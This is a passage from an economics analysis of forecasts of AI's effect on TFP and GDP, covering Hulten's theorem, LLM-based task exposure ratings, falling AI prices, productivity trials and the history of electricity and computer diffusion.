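| Fall in log cost | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Product of the four | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| TFP gain in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The table shows what follows if AI reaches a certain share of work by 2030. Its scenarios are not predictions, and it contains no evidence that AI will reach that share.

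The product in the extreme scenario is 20 times that in the modest one. In logarithms, diffusion accounts for 37 percent of that gap, and the saving and the share of tasks affected each account for a little under a third. Diffusion matters most between the modest and substantial scenarios, where it accounts for 46 percent.

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that AI does, which is 4, 12 and 30 percent in the three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 put the share at 1.4 percent. It is 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's forecast for the ten years from 2024, and 30 percent in Aghion and Bunel's. Even if AI use grew only as fast as in the modest scenario, the share would come close to Acemoglu's figure by 2030, with several years of his period left. This makes 0.66 percent hard to defend as an upper bound.

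The MIT Stone Center spreads the gains over six years and gets average increases in TFP growth of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The increase varies from year to year. In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the last year, compared with 1 percent without AI, because tasks affected, diffusion and savings rise together.

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI, and ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time at least in half.

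### From a TFP gain to a GDP gain

Hulten's theorem holds capital fixed, so a GDP forecast also needs an assumption about investment. In growth accounting, GDP growth equals TFP growth, plus capital's share of income times capital growth, plus labour's share times labour growth.

Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in step with output, so the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by one minus the capital share. With a capital share of 43 percent, the GDP gain is 1.75 times the TFP gain. If AI instead draws in investment as earlier automation technologies did, his estimate of the GDP gain rises to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent. Applying the factor of 1.75 to Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent TFP gain would give a GDP gain of about 12 percent.

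In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 13.4 percent and GDP by 32.4 percent. Firms hold 56.3 percent more capital in 2030 than they would without AI. Capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent, and using the average of those two shares, the extra capital raises output by roughly 24 percent. Together with the TFP gain, that would make GDP about 40 percent higher. But unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8 percent, which lowers output by around 5 percent and leaves GDP about a third higher.

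Firms in the model want so much capital because when software takes over a task, the whole payment for that task goes to capital, even if the task becomes only slightly cheaper. By the researchers' approximate formula, this shift creates about 60 percent of the extra demand for capital in the extreme scenario, and the rest comes from higher output. The TFP gain, by contrast, is roughly the same whether AI replaces workers or helps them. Forecasters who agree on TFP can therefore differ widely on GDP if they disagree about how much of the work AI does alone.

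How much of that demand investors meet depends on a borrowed number, the elasticity of capital supply. This is the percentage by which the capital stock rises for each 1 percent increase in what capital earns per year before depreciation. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. They started from a 2022 paper by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth in the long run when returns are higher. Converted to the AI model's units, that paper's value is about 6. Moll and his co-authors called it conservative because much of the evidence points to a less elastic supply, and the economy in their model takes decades to settle. Korinek and colleagues therefore halved it.

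They admit that even a value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They lean towards a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. They reran the scenarios with other values to show how much the results depend on this number. The table gives the results as percentages above the path without AI.

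| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, substantial scenario | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| GDP, extreme scenario | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Capital stock, extreme scenario | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Average wage, extreme scenario | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |

The elasticity changes the extreme GDP figure by a factor of two, much less than the scenario inputs do, but it determines whether the average wage rises or falls. Where capital is scarce, its owners receive more of the gain.

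The higher columns are doubtful because of how much capital they require. Capital in the model starts at 3.5 times annual GDP, so a 56 percent increase is worth nearly two years of GDP. Firms would have to add almost all of that between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, on top of ordinary investment. This would take more than half a year's GDP every year, unless computing equipment became much cheaper. The premise that compute is quick to build may hold for data centres, but the model has only one kind of capital and applies the same elasticity to all of it. The 32 percent figure is therefore much less secure than the 13 percent figure it builds on.

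### When the changes are large

Growth accountants can use Hulten's theorem over long periods because they look backwards and measure each industry's share again every year, which keeps each step small. AI forecasters don't know the future shares, so they usually apply today's shares to the whole change.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with the electricity industry. Each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance. But a large failure of the power supply would do far more damage than an equally large failure at Walmart, because Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere. The theorem is exact for large changes only if every activity keeps a constant share of spending. Otherwise the forecaster needs to correct for how those shares change with productivity.

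For an economy in which workers move freely between activities, the size of the correction depends on how easily activities substitute for one another (σ). Suppose one activity has a fifth of all spending and AI makes it more productive:

| Productivity of the activity | Output gain with a constant share | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent higher | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
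| Doubled | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| Ten times higher | 58% | 34% | 180% |

The theorem works for a 10 percent improvement whatever σ is, but for a tenfold improvement it can be far off in either direction. When σ is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on the activity as it gets cheaper, so further improvements count for less. When σ is 2, they spend a larger share on it, so further improvements count for more.

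A forecaster can remove most of the error by using the average of the share before and after the change. In the doubling example with σ at 0.5, the share falls from 20 to 15 percent, and the average gives an output gain of 12.9 percent, against an exact 12.8. But this requires an estimate of the later share. If workers could not change activity, the same doubling would raise output by only 11 percent.

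The correction has been large in some historical cases. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s cut world output by 0.61 percent, while the theorem alone gives 0.23 percent. The estimates differ because oil's share of spending rose sharply as oil became scarce. When activities need one another, the theorem also overstates the gains from improvements. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that a shift in spending towards industries with slow productivity growth, which economists call the Baumol effect, took 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014.

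Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within an industry mostly substitute for one another. A firm that improves a lot takes customers from its rivals, so Hulten's theorem understates the effect of the improvement. A forecast built from firms may therefore need an upward correction, whereas one built from industries may need a downward correction.

The error from using Hulten's theorem in AI forecasts is small until the scenarios become extreme. Korinek and colleagues solve their model both exactly and approximately, and in the substantial scenario the two answers differ by about 0.3 percentage points of TFP. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives a log gain of 0.144, or 15.5 percent, while the exact answer for the same inputs is about 13 percent. (The published 13.4 percent includes a small contribution from research.) If AI did all cognitive work ten times as productively, the formula would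 give a TFP gain of 137 percent and their exact equation 81 percent. The error therefore matters little for forecasts like Acemoglu's, which depend far more on the choice of inputs, but it is a serious problem for forecasts of transformation.

Some researchers now model many industries instead of using the simple sum. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, above the OECD's 2024 estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points. They find the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services, so the total also depends on an economy's mix of industries. A SUERF policy brief on related work, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, puts the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.3 points a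 year for countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan.

Growth accounting can also estimate AI's effect without breaking work into tasks. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, starts from firms' investment in software, research and data. His central estimate, in a talk abstract published by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery, is up to 1 percentage point a year of extra labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. This method avoids the dispute over how exposed tasks are to AI, but it assumes that recent investment trends are a guide to later ones.

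### What has little or no weight

Hulten's theorem weights each activity by its sales, so anything that nobody sells yet, including new goods and new kinds of work, has a weight of zero. Acemoglu acknowledges that gains from new tasks could exceed the savings on existing ones, but his estimate leaves them out. Korinek and colleagues include new tasks for people, but these only return wages and work to labour and don't add to the variety of things the economy can make.

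New activities can also raise GDP without making people better off. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but would also pay $19 a month to have everyone in their network, themselves included, stop using it. Counting similar products and spending on computer attacks and defences, he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. He calls this calculation very speculative, and it depends on how many AI products resemble social media.

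Unpaid use at home also has a weight of zero. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, and would otherwise have paid a lawyer $200, lowers GDP by $200 at first, even though they get the same letter. If they would otherwise have written a worse letter alone, GDP doesn't change. Korinek and colleagues put no value on household use for this reason. A GDP forecast can therefore be right and still miss much of what people gain, and better inputs to the formula wouldn't fix this.

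Research has a small weight because the United States spends only about 3.5 percent of GDP on it. A 40 percent cut in its cost would therefore count as a TFP gain of 1.4 percent. The theorem treats research like any other purchase, although new ideas can keep raising productivity in every other activity for years. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also left it out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound.

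Korinek and colleagues model AI's effect on research separately and find that it is small. Research spending in their model is a set share of GDP, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. If the increase in research spending lasted, the stock would be about 10 percent larger, but only after decades. They consider this effect a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

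## Numbers measured on older machines and models

Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, but three of the four numbers he multiplies together reflect a particular technology at a particular time. The share of tasks exposed to AI comes from ratings by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The share of those tasks worth automating comes from a study of computer vision, and the saving in labour cost comes from two early trials of generative AI.

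Economists got used to working this way with machines whose abilities hardly changed. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that an industrial robot does a fairly specific job, so researchers can count robots and sort them by function. The abilities of AI systems change with each new model and with the software around it, so Lee expects the relationship between exposure and worker outcomes to change too.

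### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation over "perhaps a decade or two". They adapted their method from research on offshoring, in which economists had used O*NET to rate how easily firms could move each occupation abroad. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, note that by one prominent estimate about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later.

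Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. The ratings describe how much an occupation depends on three abilities that they thought machines would lack for a long time: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They used the classifier to calculate a probability of computerisation for each of the 702 occupations in their data, and counted those above 0.7 as high risk.

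The classifier, trained on half of the labels, predicted the other half with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the labels came from the same group of people, so this check shows only that the group labeled consistently.

Many readers took the 47 percent as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne wrote that they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. ITIF (2022), a US technology policy think tank, replied that the economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013, which is weak evidence against a claim about what machines could do. Its comparison of occupations is stronger evidence. Employment of insurance underwriters, which it describes as the highest-risk group, grew by 16.4 percent between 2013 and 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk group, fell by 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, higher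 risk was associated with job losses, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in employment change.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that from 2019 to 2024 employment did worse in high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, while wages rose in all three groups. Frey and Osborne's ranking was therefore only slightly better than chance.

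Their assumptions about which tasks would be hard for machines have held up less well. Frey and Osborne wrote that a computer would need a store of knowledge comparable to a person's to make a subtle joke. Broady and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT-3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. Frey and Osborne also put mathematicians at low risk, because developing new principles takes creativity. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Progress on handling objects is harder to judge, because the evidence Broady and colleagues give comes largely from demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot that plays badminton.

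Newer measures identify different workers as exposed than older ones did. Frey and Osborne found that automation risk falls as pay and education rise, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared measures of AI exposure and found that it rises with pay. In Massenkoff and McCrory's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more on average than workers with no exposure. This reversal undermines forecasts of which workers will lose out if they rely on the older measures, but it may not affect growth forecasts that use only the total share of exposed work.

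Ten years after their paper, Frey and Osborne argued that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology" (Meyer, 2023, in *Fortune*). That judgement is now out of date too. Korinek and colleagues cite 2025 usage data in which people delegated the whole task to the model in about half of conversations on Claude's website, and in about three quarters of the uses that firms built into their own software.

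### A rubric from 2023

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes at equal quality, a narrower question than Frey and Osborne's. They labeled a task E1 if the model alone was enough, E2 if someone would first have to build software on top of the model, and E0 if neither would help.

The researchers combined these labels into three measures for each occupation. Alpha (α), intended as a lower bound, is the share of E1 tasks. Zeta (ζ), an upper bound, adds all the E2 tasks. Beta (β), the measure later researchers use most, adds the E2 tasks at half weight because building the extra software takes investment. In an occupation with four E1 tasks, eight E2 tasks and eight E0 tasks, α is 20 percent, β is 40 percent and ζ is 60 percent.

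The half weight was a judgement about conditions in 2023, and much of the additional software now exists. If all eight E2 tasks in the example became E1, β would rise from 40 to 60 percent without any change in which tasks people think AI can help with.

Human raters labelled O*NET's broader work activities and a subset of its tasks, and GPT-4 applied the same rubric. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two versions of the rubric, its E1 labels agreed 91 percent of the time, but their correlation was only 0.61. Agreement can easily be high when most tasks get the same label.

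"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19 percent had at least half. Lund and colleagues list many studies by universities, companies and governments from 2024 to 2026 that used its exposure scores. Researchers in Denmark and Britain had to match the American occupations to other classifications, and the Danish team could study only occupations with a clean match.

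Acemoglu used a finer set of GPT-4 ratings from the same project, which put the share of each task that AI could do at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. He set every task rated 50 percent or below to zero, which left 4,089 of about 19,000 tasks, and weighted occupations by their total pay to get 20 percent. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a paper on working conditions, still uses the GPT-4 version of β as its main measure.

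By then the models had changed a great deal. Lund and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

### What happens when other models apply the rubric

Running the rubric again with newer models produces scores that vary widely by model. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure. Agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk, and another put 51 percent. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while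 Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

Replacing Acemoglu's 20 percent with 14 percent would make his ten-year TFP gain about 0.5 percent, and replacing it with 51 percent would make it 1.7 percent. These conversions are rough because his 20 percent figure weights occupations by pay and uses a stricter threshold for counting tasks.

Yin and colleagues also tested how the choice of rater affects research on employment. They compared changes over time in places and groups with more and less exposure. The estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold between raters. At the county level, one rater's scores produced a significant negative effect, while another's produced a positive effect that was indistinguishable from zero.

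Other researchers have found more agreement on which jobs rank highest. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares ratings of British jobs and finds that one company's model reproduces another's ranking with a reliability of 0.756. The exposure levels differ widely, however, with the share of jobs rated above 0.5 ranging from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether a model could learn them through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success. Three newer models gave similar results, with pairwise agreement between 0.87 and 0.97.

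Some of this agreement comes from separating physical tasks from the rest, which is easy. The scores in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlate at about 0.92 with β from 2023, but at only about 0.4 without the tasks that the models ruled out as physical. Both sets of scores put roofing below office work in exposure, but they agree much less on how office tasks compare with one another. A growth forecast depends on the level of exposure, and the raters differ most on that level.

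Yin and colleagues point out that asking a model what models can do is also circular, and they advise researchers to report results from several raters. Mouchel and colleagues (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, try to reduce the problem by making the model look up evidence and consider each task's physical and social setting before it answers. Fewer tasks need additional software than in the 2023 ratings, as expected now that AI agents can browse and use digital tools themselves. But more tasks get no exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues attribute to stricter rating, since GPT-4 had probably imagined time savings in borderline cases. The 2023 scores may therefore be too low for some tasks and too high for others, so a forecaster can't correct them with a single factor for progress.

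*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank and colleagues, 2023) compared exposure scores from many studies, including Frey and Osborne's, across occupations. The scores correlated weakly, and some pairs correlated negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but adding all of them to a model that already included other information about occupations explained another 18 percentage points of the variation in that risk. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) traces some of the disagreement to researchers' decisions, such as how much credit to give tasks that need extra software and how to weight tasks within a job.

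### Measuring what people use AI for

Massenkoff and McCrory avoid part of the problem by drawing on records of how people use Claude. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task as covered if β is above zero and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks where Claude only assists get half. They then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by its share of working time.

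The results are far below the theoretical ratings. In computing and mathematical occupations, there is scope for AI in 94 percent of tasks under β, but Claude covers 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and 30 percent of workers have none. Korinek and colleagues report that observed exposure averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in others. The average across the economy is 14 percent, which is the figure they start from.

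The old ratings have some value for identifying where AI use can occur. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as exposed in 2023 account for 97 percent of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory matched to tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory's own measure omits the other 3 percent because it excludes every task that the 2023 ratings put at zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared observed exposure with employment projections by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure is associated with 0.6 percentage points less projected growth from 2024 to 2034, while β shows no such relationship. This is modest support for their measure, since by their own account the bureau's past projections have been little better than extending old trends.

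Observed use has limits as a basis for forecasts, because Claude's users are not representative of workers and much of what they do is coding. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Yin and Burhan Ogut compare measures built from different companies' records, and the choice of platform shifts their employment estimates by 42 to 93 percent. Usage figures also go out of date. The 14 percent figure uses data from late 2025, so it is already a year old and probably too low.

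Researchers can also give AI real work and grade the results. Lund and colleagues describe the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents projects that professionals had done remotely. When the index came out in 2025, agents completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. This figure also reflects the models available at the time, but the index's creators can repeat the test with each new model without relying on any model's judgment.

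### The 23 percent and the price of AI

Acemoglu took his estimate of the share of exposed tasks worth automating from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (software that interprets images). They estimated that within ten years firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision. Acemoglu applied this figure to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He called this "not an innocuous" step and wrote that he had no other source.

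The costs of adopting computer vision and language models can differ a great deal. A bakery that wants a camera system to spot damaged loaves may have to collect pictures of its own loaves and pay engineers to train and maintain the system, which is worthwhile only if inspecting loaves takes up many hours. For help with letters to suppliers, the same bakery can pay for each use of a model that another company has already trained. A low share of work worth automating with vision is therefore weak evidence of a low share for language.

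Acemoglu estimated that if the cost of computer vision fell by 10 percent a year, firms might automate 30 percent of exposed tasks, and his ten-year TFP gain would rise to about 0.9 percent. He considered a 10 percent annual fall "quite aggressive". He argued that the cost of a whole task falls more slowly than the price of chips, because the task also needs programming and data, and because existing AI designs have limits.

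Prices have since fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

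A price that falls 10 percent a year for ten years drops by a factor of 2.9. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, AI prices fall that much in about five months. Aghion and Bunel, who criticize Acemoglu, replace his 23 percent with 50 percent, based on a fall of 22 percent a year. Even that rate adds up to only a 12-fold fall over the decade, and AI prices have been falling by slightly more than that in a single year. Epoch AI's estimate covers better models as well as cheaper chips, so it addresses Acemoglu's point about the limits of existing designs.

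A fall in the price of AI models doesn't remove the other costs of using them. Suppose a task costs $30 by hand. With AI it costs $20 for the model and $14 for briefing, checking and fitting the work into the firm's systems, a total of $34, so the firm doesn't use AI. A year later the model's price has fallen 13-fold to $1.54, the total is $15.54, and the firm saves almost half. A further 13-fold fall saves it only another $1.42. If the other costs were $32, the firm would not use AI even if the model were free.

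Falling model prices therefore quickly make many tasks worth automating and then stop mattering, because the other costs determine whether the remaining tasks are worth automating. Firms may also choose a newer, more expensive model over a cheaper one of last year's quality, so their bills can rise while the price of a given ability falls. Even if every exposed task became worth automating, Acemoglu's result would rise only to 2.9 percent over ten years, which is more than four times his forecast but less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

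### Time saved in trials

The 27 percent saving is the average of two numbers, 40 and 14. The first comes from an online experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in which people from a range of white-collar occupations wrote press releases, short reports or analyses designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Those with access to ChatGPT-3.5 finished 40 percent faster, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher.

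The 14 percent figure comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023), who studied a customer service company. Some of its staff got a custom AI tool that suggested replies they could copy. Staff with the tool resolved customers' problems about 14 percent faster on average, but the most productive fifth did not improve. Customers reported a slight fall in quality, which was not statistically significant.

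Acemoglu's baseline leaves out a third trial, by Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers with an AI assistant set up a web server 55.8 percent faster. He thought the task was too well defined, and the assistant too familiar with it, to represent other work. Including the trial would raise the average saving to 36 percent and the ten-year TFP gain to 0.89 percent. His choice was reasonable, but it leaves one experiment on short writing tasks and one on customer service to represent all exposed work in the economy.

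Later trials give a wide range around his figure. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally lower gains in studies of changes that researchers didn't introduce themselves. Part of the gain on simple tasks may come from workers who submit the AI's output without changing it. In Denmark, the effects of AI on workers' economic outcomes were below 1 percent. This is consistent with the trials, since a worker can write a report faster without earning more or working fewer hours, but it is a reason not to multiply a trial result by the number of people who use AI.

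AI slowed experienced programmers in a 2025 study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 programmers did in software projects they knew well. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected to be 24 percent faster. The sample was small and the tools dated from early 2025. It is still unclear who gains most from AI. The METR result fits the lack of improvement among the best customer service staff, but it fits less well with the conclusion of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that people gain more on projects they know.

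Programming has also changed since then. Broady and colleagues report that by 2026 Spotify had announced that most of its developers only needed to review code written by AI. A trial of an assistant that suggests the next few lines of code provides little evidence about that way of working.

For their 2026 starting point, Korinek and colleagues use cost savings of 26 to 36 percent, based on newer field trials and on firms at the frontier. The lower end is almost the same as Acemoglu's 27 percent. Of his three borrowed measurements, this one has held up best, at least for typical use in 2025. Estimates from conversations with Claude are much higher, at about 80 percent. But people mostly bring AI the tasks it does well, which biases the sample, and transcripts don't show the time they spend afterwards checking the answers.

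The table shows how Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain of 0.66 percent changes when one input takes another value from this evidence and the others stay the same.

| Input | New value | Basis | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share (20%) | 14% | Lowest average from Yin and colleagues | 0.5% |
| | 51% | Highest average from Yin and colleagues | 1.7% |
| Share worth automating (23%) | 30% | Cost of vision falls 10% a year | 0.9% |
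| | 100% | Every exposed task is worth automating | 2.9% |
| Saving in labour cost (27%) | 15% | Low end of field experiments | 0.4% |
| | 60% | High end of controlled experiments | 1.5% |
| | 80% | Conversations with Claude | 2.0% |

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu's lower estimate, 0.53 percent, depends on how he separates easy tasks from hard ones. He calls a task easy if people can observe whether it went well and a fairly simple rule connects the action to the result. He calls it hard if success depends on context and has no clear measure, so AI has to learn mostly by copying what people do.

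To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks, he started with the verb in each task description. "Compute", "draft", "grade" and "transcribe" count as easy, while "advise", "diagnose", "hire" and "care" count as hard. His assistant also classified O*NET's 332 broader work activities and a random sample of 500 tasks by hand, and he trained an algorithm on the sample to classify the rest. The algorithm gave maintaining equipment records a 98 percent probability of being easy, and interviewing applicants for credit cards 10 percent. Weighted by pay, the tasks classified as easy make up the 73 percent in his calculation.

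The distinction itself has held up fairly well. AI has made some of its most striking progress where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong. Programmers, whose code either runs or fails, have the highest observed exposure. "Evaluate scholarly work" is on Acemoglu's list of hard activities, and AI still does it badly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and had them choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

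The classification of tasks by their verbs fits current AI less well. Writing counts as easy, so the algorithm gives a 67 percent probability that writing academic papers about climate studies is an easy task, which Acemoglu himself thought understated the difficulty. The classification may also overstate the difficulty of advising and caring, since Broady and colleagues cite studies in which AI recognises and responds to emotional cues about as well as people do. How difficult a task is for a person is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. By Acemoglu's definition, proving a theorem is easier for AI to learn than judging whether a research proposal is worth funding.

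His guess of 7 percent for the saving on hard tasks makes little difference to the forecast. The ten-year TFP gain would be 0.48 percent if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, and 0.66 percent if it saved as much on them as on easy tasks. The saving on easy tasks matters much more. If it rose to 55 percent, the value Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 in their extreme scenario, and the saving on hard tasks stayed at 7 percent, the gain would be 1.0 percent, almost twice his lower estimate.

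## Adoption speeds taken from electricity and computers

After estimating how much AI saves on a task, a forecaster still has to decide how quickly people will adopt it, which sets the diffusion term in the shared formula. AI is still spreading, so forecasters usually borrow a speed from electricity or computers. AI Frontiers, for example, says electricity took 40 years to integrate and computers took 20.

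Adoption speeds taken from electricity and computers combine the delays from invention to first use, from first use to wide use, and from wide use to higher measured productivity. Each delay has its own causes, so one can shrink while the others stay the same.

### Electricity in American factories

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) dates electricity to 1882. Factories got their first electric motors in about 1884, and 45 years later, in 1929, motors made up about 78 percent of the capacity for driving machinery, according to Devine (1983). The economist Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, where he tried to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He pointed out that in 1899 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power.

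*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electric motors' share of factory mechanical power at just over 50 percent in 1919. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before then, and it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

First use took about two years, and electricity took another 35 to reach half of factory power. Productivity growth then sped up almost immediately, so nearly all of the delay came while electricity was spreading.

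David and Wright give several reasons for the slow spread. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917. Factory owners also had working plants designed for steam or water power, where an engine turned long shafts and belts carried the power to the machines. Replacing these plants early didn't pay, so many owners kept the old layout and added electric motors that each turned a section of the shafting, a system called group drive.

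The larger gains came when owners built new plants in the 1920s and gave each machine its own motor (unit drive). They no longer needed heavy shafts overhead, so they could use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of production. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. A count of motors would not have distinguished group drive from unit drive, although that difference explains much of the gain.

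David and Wright attribute the 1920s surge in factory productivity to electrification together with a change in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers for longer. The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing. TFP in the private economy as a whole rose by about 22 percent over the 1920s, compared with 76 percent in manufacturing. A forecaster who credits electricity with the full rise in factory productivity and applies it to a whole economy uses too large a number.

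### What the 45-year average measures

The most widely cited figure for slow adoption comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, based on data for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries.

An adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its estimated arrival in a country. Researchers estimated arrival dates from records of quantities, such as steamship tonnage or kilowatt-hours of electricity, using a model in which use grows steeply after a technology arrives and then more slowly. If use is still climbing steeply in one country and flattening in another, they infer that the technology arrived later in the first. They choose the arrival date that best fits the whole path of use. The lag reveals little about how long a country then takes to move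 from a few users to most.

The 45-year average lag also covers many poor countries. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn gives an average of 47 years and shows how far the United States differed from the average for each technology. Subtracting that difference gives American lags of about 20 years for electricity, 8 for personal computers and 5 for the internet. A forecast of US growth that uses the 45-year figure therefore reflects mostly the experience of other countries.

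In the 2008 draft, newer inventions arrive sooner, and the lag shortens by 4.3 years for each decade of later invention. This trend can't continue to AI, because it reaches zero for inventions of about the year 2000, and Comin and Hobijn write that it cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues, who extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, find average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. However, their 4G data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Some of their recent technologies also arrived slowly, with electric cars taking 37 years from a 1973 prototype and solar power taking 56 years from the first silicon cell.

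Generative AI has almost none of this delay, because people in most countries could open ChatGPT in a browser soon after its release. A forecaster can therefore leave out the 45 years, but still has to estimate how long wide use or higher productivity will take.

### The productivity J-curve

Even after a technology is in wide use, official statistics can miss its effect for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that firms have to invest in new processes, training and data before a general-purpose technology pays off. National accounts record little of this investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms invest and too high when they later benefit.

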